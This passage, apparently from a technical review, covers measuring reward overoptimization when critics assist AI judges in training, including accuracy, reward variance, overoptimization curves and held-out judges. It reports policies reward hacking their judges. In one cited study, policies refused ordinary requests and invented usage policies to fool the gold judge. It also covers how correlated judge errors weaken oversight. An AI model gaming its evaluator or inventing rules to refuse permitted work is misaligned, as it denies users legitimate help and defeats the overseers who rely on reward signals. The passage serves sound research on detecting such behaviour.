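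Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they moved less towards the chatbot's preferred answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. That last analysis was unplanned, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, the assistance helped on exactly the confident errors that a policy in training would exploit, an improvement hidden by the average. In a second, less encouraging study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, whether or not they had the model's guidance on what to look for.

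The form of the assistance matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. When an AI assistant showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better where the assistant was right and no worse where it was wrong. As people gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to lower their accuracy. A critic that helps new raters in a short trial may therefore stop helping them, or make them less accurate, by the end of a long data collection.

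However, there is evidence that people can use opposing arguments to correct themselves, at least when nobody has trained the debaters to win. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Roughly half started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single advocate produced no gain. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

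### The outputs a test leaves out

As the previous section explained, accuracy on a fixed set of outputs can mislead because training changes what the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of outputs matters even before training begins. For the reward models it studies, accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs ranked in the right order. One reward model, trained only on other models' outputs, ranked 76% of pairs correctly on such outputs but only 59% on outputs from the policy that was about to be trained. Another, trained only on that policy's outputs, scored 63% on other models' outputs and 66% on the policy's. The first would look better on a standard benchmark, even though it is less accurate on the outputs it will have to score. Reward models like the first were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking.

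Testing the judge on fresh outputs from the starting policy doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of their training labels. Each model in turn supplied the true reward, while the other nine served as imperfect judges. They then optimized a policy against each judge and measured how well the judge's accuracy predicted the result. Accuracy on outputs from the starting policy was not consistently a better predictor than accuracy on a mixed set of outputs from many models.

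The quality of the outputs in the test mattered more. For PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the best predictor was accuracy at telling excellent outputs from middling ones. For best-of-n, it was accuracy at telling middling outputs from poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy soon produces mostly high-quality outputs and the judge's mistakes about poor ones stop mattering. A critic that is very good at exposing obvious errors would therefore do well on an ordinary test set but help little late in training.

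Suppose a judge gives its highest score to one kind of worthless output, which makes up 1% of what the policy writes. A critic corrects all the judge's other mistakes, raising its accuracy from 80% to 99%. If developers then draw 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one is of the worthless kind is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The judge picks such an output whenever one is present, so the chance of keeping one is about 63% both with and without the critic.

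Wen and colleagues found such differences between judges of similar accuracy. With one source of true reward, stronger best-of-n selection caused almost no decline in that reward. With another, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly every judge, including some that were as accurate as judges in the first group. A later section describes a parallel case in which AI judges agreed with gold labels to a similar degree but had different training results.

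### Rewards that don't separate the outputs

A judge can also rank every output correctly and still provide little training signal. Many training runs use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If every answer gets the same reward, the rewards don't push the policy towards any of them. Partial ties also weaken the signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight answers, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Of the 28 pairs these answers form, 15 are tied, a tie rate of 53.6%.

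A more accurate judge may well produce more ties. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong but some come much closer than others. A judge that is never mistaken about right and wrong gives all eight a zero. A critic that helps the judge find the fatal flaw in every answer would raise its accuracy and remove whatever reward the near misses had been getting. (A judge that broke the ties at random would be no better, since the policy would be learning from noise.)

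Razin and colleagues prove a general result about this. They define reward variance as the spread of rewards across the outputs that a policy is likely to produce for a given prompt. Training needs a certain time to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount, and their theorem sets a minimum for that time which grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore raises the minimum tenfold. High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. A reward model could rank a thousand outputs perfectly with scores that all lie between 0.500 and 0.501.

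A second theorem proves a more extreme version of this for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible output. There is always a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises as slowly as one likes, and an almost wholly inaccurate one under which it rises fast. The inaccurate model gives one good output a far higher reward than any other. Training then quickly shifts the policy towards that output, so how the model ranks the rest hardly matters.

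To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a high-quality reward model as the true reward and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. One judge was a compressed copy of the true reward, which ranked outputs the same way but gave them scores that were closer together. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own output pairs correctly. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of the compressed judge and shouldn't be taken as typical. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

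This evidence is about how quickly a policy improves. An inaccurate judge with high variance can produce the better policy after a few passes through the data, but with longer training that policy stops improving sooner and may get worse as reward hacking sets in. In another experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but no matching rise in the true reward. Still, for a developer with a fixed training budget, a critic that reduces the variance of the judge's scores could lead to a worse policy even if the judge ranked every response correctly.

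### Accuracy and training in the same experiment

Zhang and colleagues measured a judge's accuracy and evaluated the policy trained on its rewards. The judge wrote its own critiques, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about separate critics, but it isolates the effect of reading a critique before deciding. The tasks were open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the answer mentions that iron tablets can upset the stomach. The judge marked each criterion true or false, and the weighted share of criteria met became the reward.

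The researchers had judges write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, against each of two judges. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model not used in training, graded the results on four test sets, giving 16 settings in total. Writing the verdict before the critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of them.

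Averaging their results over the four test sets shows where the advantage came from:

| Policy | Judge | Critique, then verdict | Verdict only | Verdict, then critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.270 | 0.286 | 0.297 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.420 |

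The only large difference is in the first row, which involves the weaker judge. Many of the 16 gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On one medical test, for instance, verdict-first scored 0.261 and critique-first 0.260, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.005. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a seven-billion-parameter policy, verdict-first beat critique-first by less than 0.01 on three of the four tests and lost by 0.035 on the fourth.

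Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate critiques, which then anchor its verdict. The first row of the table fits this explanation, since dropping the critique brought more than half of the improvement. It is harder to say why a critique written after the verdict should do better than none. A language model writes from left to right, so the critique can't alter a verdict that precedes it. Perhaps the instruction to justify a verdict changes how the judge reaches it, or perhaps the remaining difference is noise.

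Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on answers that the policies had written during training, using the majority verdict of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the gold label. The verdict-first judge was the most accurate of the three judges in five of eight comparisons, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have made roughly the right choice here. But it was also more lenient than the critique-first judge. It recognized more of the criteria that answers met (a higher true-positive rate) and caught fewer of the failures (a lower true-negative rate). The policies improved anyway, though with more training they might learn to exploit the extra false acceptances.

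The mismatch between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained was clearer when the researchers replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, ratings agreed less well with the gold labels in all four comparisons, yet they trained the better policy in seven of eight. Across both judges, ratings reduced the tie rate in every comparison, which is consistent with the finer scale giving the policy more to learn from. However, the two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating one point off gets 90% credit, whereas a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

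Ties are not a full explanation either. None of the three orders of critique and verdict consistently reduced them. In one medical run, giving a verdict without a critique produced ties in 69% of pairs, compared with 35% when the critique came first, yet the trained policies scored almost the same on the matching test (0.323 and 0.321). GPT-OSS-120B both helped set the gold labels and graded the final policies, so any bias in its judgments would count as quality in both measurements.

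### What a gain in accuracy is still worth

Accuracy is a useful predictor of training results. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a judge's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of outputs chosen by best-of-n and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO. Razin and colleagues, whose theorems are the strongest case against relying on accuracy alone, still call it desirable because accurate reward models are usually less open to hacking. Policies trained on accurate rewards also tended to reach a given level of true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because selection depends only on the ranking of outputs and not on how far apart their scores are.

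A critic that adds no accuracy is therefore unlikely to help. It could still help by correcting a rare error that the judge rewards highly, which would barely change average accuracy, but a developer would need a specific reason to expect this. Elasky and colleagues recommend an inexpensive audit before anyone uses a critic to set rewards. It tests whether the critic classifies outputs better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks what the critic tells it. In their data, a critic that failed the audit made almost no difference.

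The audit is more informative if the outputs come from a policy already trained against the unassisted judge, since these include the errors that judge rewards. Developers can then see whether the judge accepts fewer of the highest-scored bad outputs with the critic's help. They still won't see the errors that are rewarded only when the critic is in place, because no policy has yet been trained against the assisted judge.

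## Plotting judge reward against true reward as optimization increases

Because a critic may only delay gaming, developers need to test the assisted judge at more than one level of optimization. To plot an overoptimization curve, they measure judge reward and true reward on the starting policy, optimize a little against the judge, measure both again, and repeat. The graph shows each reward as a line, with the amount of optimization on the horizontal axis. Overoptimization begins where the true reward line turns downwards.

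### Curves from a synthetic gold standard

These curves require many measurements of true reward, and collecting that many from people is too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. They acknowledge that this setup leaves out one source of error, the mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

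Developers can plot the whole best-of-n curve from one large pool of outputs. They rank the pool by judge reward and, for each n, calculate each output's chance of ranking highest in a random subset of n outputs. The average true reward, weighted by those chances, is the point on the curve for that n.

For the horizontal axis, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-n they calculated as

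KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. Keeping the best of 20 outputs gives a KL of 2.05, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.91. They found that true reward followed simple formulas in d, the square root of KL, when the starting policy's true reward counts as zero. The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero.

| Method | True reward | d at the peak | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
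| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) |

Here α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. (This β is not the penalty coefficient from earlier sections.) Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit the data, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula, which they settled on using results up to n = 1,000, passed a demanding test by predicting the results up to n = 60,000.

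"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that ordinary noise in the judge's scores makes α smaller than the judge's own rate of increase, and that β mostly reflects the judge's failures on outputs unlike those it was trained on. If so, a critic that made the judge's scores less noisy would raise α, and one that exposed flaws that become common only late in optimization would lower β.

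The smooth curves are averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the judge scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers. Out of 100, the top answer was a confused sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher judge reward than the sponge and a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model rated it slightly above the sponge. A curve averaged over only a handful of questions could therefore have almost any shape.

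### An invented comparison

Suppose developers run best-of-n against two judges and both curves follow the formula with α = 1. The unassisted judge has β = 0.35 and the assisted judge has β = 0.25.

| n | d | True reward, unassisted | True reward, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.34 | 0.66 |

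The unassisted curve peaks at 0.71 near n = 20. The assisted curve peaks at 1.00 near n = 147, then loses a third of that by n = 60,000. Developers who stopped at n = 20 would see the assisted version ahead and still improving, with no sign of overoptimization. Stopping at n = 100 would be more misleading. By then the unassisted curve has dropped to 0.64 while the assisted one is still rising slowly, so the critic would seem to have eliminated overoptimization when it has only delayed it.

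The critic in this example helps. It lowers β from 0.35 to 0.25, which stretches the curve by a factor of 1.4 both in height and along the d axis, so the best achievable true reward is 40% higher. But developers benefit only if they stop optimizing early enough, because the assisted version at n = 60,000 has a lower true reward than the unassisted one at n = 20.

With reinforcement learning, the peak can move much further. If a critic raises α/β from 3 to 4, the peak moves from d = 7.4 to d = 20.1 (a KL of 55 to about 400). A run long enough to show the unassisted policy's decline might stop well before the assisted policy's peak.

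### Making the comparison fair

Policies trained for the same number of steps haven't necessarily been optimized equally. If an unassisted policy's true reward peaks at step 1,000 and is clearly declining by step 2,000, a critic that only halved the policy's learning speed would put the assisted policy at its peak at step 2,000. The critic would then appear to have reduced overoptimization, but the two curves would coincide if plotted against KL. This is a practical concern because the debate runs by Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. A KL penalty can mislead in the same way, since Gao and colleagues found that adding one had much the same effect on true reward as stopping early.

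Matching on KL works reasonably well when both versions use the same optimization method. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL. Matching works badly across methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. KL also includes changes unrelated to reward. For example, when one model serves as both policy and critic, learning to criticize may alter how it writes solutions, and some of its KL would then come from that change rather than from optimization against the judge.

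Judge reward is a useful second measure of optimization, alongside KL. Gao and colleagues found that the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when plotted against judge reward than against KL. But judges with and without a critic don't score on the same scale. A reward of 0.8 is presumably harder to get from a judge who has just read a list of objections. Developers can therefore express each judge's reward as a gain over the starting policy, in units of the standard deviation of that judge's scores, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* does for its reward models. If the policy trained with critique assistance has higher true reward at equal KL and also at equal standardized judge reward, slower learning is unlikely to be the reason.

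For best-of-n, using equal n doesn't guarantee equal KL. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL. In the paper's simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The true KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when every output is very improbable, as with long texts, but it can be far too high for short answers.

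Tied scores cause a similar problem, which their main analysis avoids by assuming that no two outputs get the same reward. A judge that votes eight times can give only nine different scores. If a fifth of outputs get full marks, best-of-n with a large n amounts to picking at random from that fifth, and KL stops rising at log 5, or about 1.6. A critic that helped the judge distinguish among those outputs would let optimization continue, so the assisted judge would be under more optimization pressure at the same n.

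A critic also takes extra computation, which developers could have spent on the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to choose between pairs of outputs. A separate gold model, trained on Reddit votes, compared the resulting stories, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. With a four-billion-parameter policy, replacing a judge of the same size with one of 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1488 to 1719. A fair test of a critic therefore needs a third condition, in which the unassisted judge gets the same extra computation, whether as a larger model, more votes or longer reasoning.

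The same applies to training data. If the critic learned from additional labels, the unassisted judge should have them too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* estimates what extra labels are worth. In its theoretical model, a judge learns about outputs from M pairwise comparisons, and the gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL that developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimization can't be expected to help and may do harm. The limit rises slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles log M.

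To test this, the researchers trained small reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 outputs. The highest true reward was nearly linear in √log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A linear fit in log M was almost as good for that model, at 0.990, but √log M fitted better for the larger ones. The researchers trained no policies and used no human labels. The limit also assumes that the comparisons are the judge's only source of information. A critic that examines each new output could supply more, so it could in principle raise the limit, which extra optimization could not do.

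### How far to run, and how often

Raychev and colleagues give an example where which judge looks better depends on the stopping point. They trained one policy against a judge fine-tuned for the task and another against the same model without fine-tuning. Both judges reasoned before giving a verdict. The first policy peaked at 803 Elo but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the second was at 542. The fine-tuned judge therefore looks better if the policies are compared at their peaks, but worse if they are compared at step 460.

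Kenton and colleagues point out that developers can't identify the best place to stop without true labels. Comparing only the peaks therefore assumes knowledge that developers won't have in practice. It makes sense to report true reward both at the peak and at a stopping point chosen before the run, and to continue optimizing well past the unassisted policy's peak.

The run length needed to reach the peak varies between models. Under fine-tuned judges that reasoned first, Raychev and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and their four-billion-parameter policy around step 320. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affects where the peak occurs, but they measured its position in KL instead of training steps, so the two findings may not conflict. The newer study's surviving KL records can't show whether they do, because earlier processing altered at least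 some of the values and even made some negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Developers should keep the raw KL measurements.

A single run per judge is weak evidence. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated almost every setup with eight random seeds, grouped the measurements by KL, and calculated the mean and standard deviation in each group. In some setups, a few runs overoptimized badly and never recovered, which an average can conceal. The measured peak also tends to be an overestimate because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. One remedy is to choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its true reward on another.

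### What the shapes suggest

If a critic reduces gaming, the assisted curve should peak higher than the unassisted one and stay high well past the point where the other declines. If the critic only slows the policy down, the assisted curve reaches the same height later, and the difference disappears when both curves are plotted against KL. The invented critic above falls in between, with a higher peak and a later decline. If the critic overcorrects, the assisted curve lies below the unassisted one at the same level of optimization, perhaps because the judge now rejects good work along with bad. That curve may never decline, because true reward never rose much. So a consistently small gap between judge reward and true reward is not enough to show that a critic works.

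True reward often rises and then falls as optimization increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, with several reward models. But an imperfect judge doesn't always produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge whose scores are all too high by the same amount, an error that doesn't affect best-of-n.

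Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes for the true-reward curve: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate decline. They state a theorem that for best-of-n and similar methods the curve turns at most once, whatever the true reward. If that were right, developers who had seen a curve turn once would know its direction from then on.

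A simple case shows that the theorem can't hold so generally. Rank all outputs by judge reward, and let the correct ones be those in the top 1% and those between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The chance that best-of-n keeps a correct output is

(0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

The curve rises from 41% at n = 1 to 63% at n = 4, falls to 29% at n = 25, and rises again to 95% at n = 300. If the top 0.01% were wrong as well, it would eventually fall a second time. A critic that removes the errors behind the first decline may leave rarer ones that matter only under stronger optimization. Even a long run past the first peak therefore supports conclusions only about the range it covers.

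Wolf and colleagues asked the same question about iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect new preferences on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize again. They wanted to know whether this resolves overoptimization, only postpones it, or leads to a recurring cycle of overoptimization in different forms. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their main reward models had 70 million. A gold model with seven billion parameters supplied the preferences.

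In the first round, true reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and dropped below zero. By the fourth round, it was higher at the same KL and stayed positive even beyond 200, which suggests that overoptimization really fell. But improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained. Wolf and colleagues also tested a version that kept the amount of training data constant by sampling from all rounds. This version still did much better than the first round, so the gain didn't come only from having more data, though using all the data worked best.

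Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. This is a reason to test critique assistance with the critic present from the start of training, since a critic added halfway through might fail only because the policy was already too overoptimized to recover.

### What an average leaves out

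Wolf and colleagues argue that comparing average rewards misses disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, which have the most influence on optimization, so they compared whole distributions of rewards. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the trained reward model and the gold model, and rescaled each set of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The discrepancy fell at first but rose again at high KL in every round, even though the gap between the average rewards narrowed from one round to the next.

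This measure doesn't compare the two scores of each output, so it can miss a judge's errors. If a judge ranked outputs in exactly the reverse order of their quality, and the scores were spread symmetrically, the two distributions would be identical and the discrepancy would be zero. Developers should therefore also compare judge reward with true reward for each output, especially the outputs the judge scores highest.

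Even a perfect record of true reward can't show which errors remain, so it can't distinguish what Lamparth and colleagues call "success" from "contaminated success". In the earlier example with two flaws, the critic that exposed flaw A left 35% of outputs correct and 65% with flaw B. A different critic might have reduced both flaws by the same proportion, leaving 41% of outputs with flaw A and 24% with flaw B. True reward would be 35% in both cases, but only the first critic displaced the errors.

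In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, the policy and the judge each had four billion parameters, and the judge answered without reasoning. When the researchers looked at the stories from the policy's peak, they found that 94% began with the same line. The gold model rated these stories far above the policy's earlier ones, so the curve showed only improvement.

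## Scoring the trained policy with a stronger judge kept out of training

Without an answer key, developers usually estimate true reward with a held-out judge, an evaluator that scores the trained policy but isn't used to train it. They normally choose a stronger model than the training judge so that it catches some of the errors the training judge rewards. But it can't correct for mistakes that both judges make, and the policy may learn to exploit exactly those.

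### The procedure

Developers choose the held-out judge and fix its prompt before training starts. After that, its scores must not influence the reward, the prompts of the training judge and critic, or the choice of checkpoint. Using the scores to choose a checkpoint is a form of best-of-n selection. A developer who scores 30 checkpoints with the held-out judge and keeps the highest-scoring one will favour whichever checkpoint best exploits that judge's mistakes.

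At regular intervals, the current policy answers prompts reserved for evaluation, and both judges score the answers. To test a critic, developers do this for a policy trained with the critic and for one trained without it. The held-out judge should see only the policy's answer, because a critique that misleads the training judge might mislead a stronger judge too.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure without a critic. They trained policies on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each question had a rubric, or list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to questions from a different benchmark. Claude cost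 at least 20 times as much per token, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for training.

In the medical run with an eight-billion-parameter policy, the scores from Claude and GPT-4o mini both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

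### What a widening gap shows

The size of the gap between the two judges' scores means little, since a strict judge always scores below a lenient one. Yang and colleagues therefore look only for divergence, where one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. A constant bias in either judge can't cause this, because it moves that judge's whole curve up or down. They acknowledge that divergence could also occur if the held-out judge's errors changed along with the policy, for instance if it gave low scores to a new style that readers would find perfectly good. They therefore looked at the outputs and found increasingly uniform, template-like answers, which suggests that the policy was really gaming the training judge.

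A critic makes the size of the gap even harder to interpret, because assisted and unassisted judges score on different scales. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing the two policies' held-out scores directly, since the held-out judge scores both on the same scale.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses a more specific measure than the gap. Its held-out evaluator is a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each checkpoint, the exploitation rate is calculated over the criteria that the training judge now marks as met but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject. The exploitation rate measures how much of what the policy has just learned is gaming, whereas the gap also includes disagreements that existed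 before training.

With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Requiring unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative, since an error that even one panel member misses doesn't count.

### What a closed gap leaves open

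Judges who apply the same incomplete rubric can agree that a policy is improving when it is getting worse. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the training judge's scores and the panel's scores rose together. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

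About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalized errors. The verdicts given without a rubric also came from models and could be wrong, although a separate count found that incorrect claims increased during training. A held-out judge should therefore assess overall quality as well as the criteria used in training. Otherwise, a critic that helps the training judge apply a poor rubric more strictly will appear to have solved overoptimization.

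A held-out judge's average score can also hide a new failure, even if the judge has all the correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy then abstained on 98% of new questions of this type, but its overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the change.

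### A policy that satisfied both judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a stronger judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge to score answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, then used these scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 models as training judges. Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning.

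The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement. They then trained three policies of four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test instructions but supplied none of the rewards directly.

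| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's score from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gold judge | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gold judge | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning learned by practice alone | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
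| 8B, reasoning learned by practice alone | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |

Agreement on the fixed test set didn't predict these outcomes. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than a point but produced opposite results. A larger judge without reasoning raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either. When the gold judge wrote rubrics for each instruction, the 14B judge's agreement rose above that of both successful reasoning judges, but the policies trained with it still gamed it in the usual way.

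If the fourth row had come from a judge with a critic, and the first from the same judge without one, developers would probably have concluded that the critic greatly reduced gaming. The gold judge's score for the fourth-row policy kept rising long after the others had declined, and nearly matched the training judge's score. But it rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so Liu and colleagues suspected that the policies had discovered a new strategy.

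The researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had stopped doing the tasks. A policy would refuse an ordinary request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. They inspected more than 100 outputs from one policy, and all of them followed this strategy. The gold judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate it. The researchers tried several stronger warnings about this specific trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

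The gold judge was not fully independent. The successful training judges had learned from its scores and reasoning, so a policy that fooled them might well fool it too. But the exploit also worked on a judge with no role in the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a policy based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. The same policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and policies based on two other models did less well on the benchmark.

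The earlier example with two flaws shows how a held-out score can mislead. Suppose the held-out judge accepts correct outputs and outputs with flaw B, but rejects those with flaw A. It would accept 48% of outputs from the policy trained without a critic (17% correct and 31% with flaw B). It would accept almost all outputs from the policy trained with the critic whose silence favored flaw B (14% correct and 86% with flaw B). The held-out score would about double while true reward fell. The training judge's average score would go from 40 points above the held-out judge's to 6 points below it.

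This is a particular risk for critique assistance, because the errors that still earn reward are mostly ones the critic misses. If the held-out judge resembles the critic, it will tend to miss them too, and its scores will overstate the benefit. Developers would then believe that critique assistance had reduced overoptimization when it had only shifted it towards errors that both the critic and the judge miss.

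### How often models make the same mistakes

Raw agreement exaggerates how similar two models are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

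Their version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In one study, nine judges marked other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the mechanism, in which a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

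Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, confirmed the problem with newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The effective number of independent judges among n judges whose errors have average correlation ρ is

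n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Errors were about as correlated among frontier judges from different companies (0.42 on average) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

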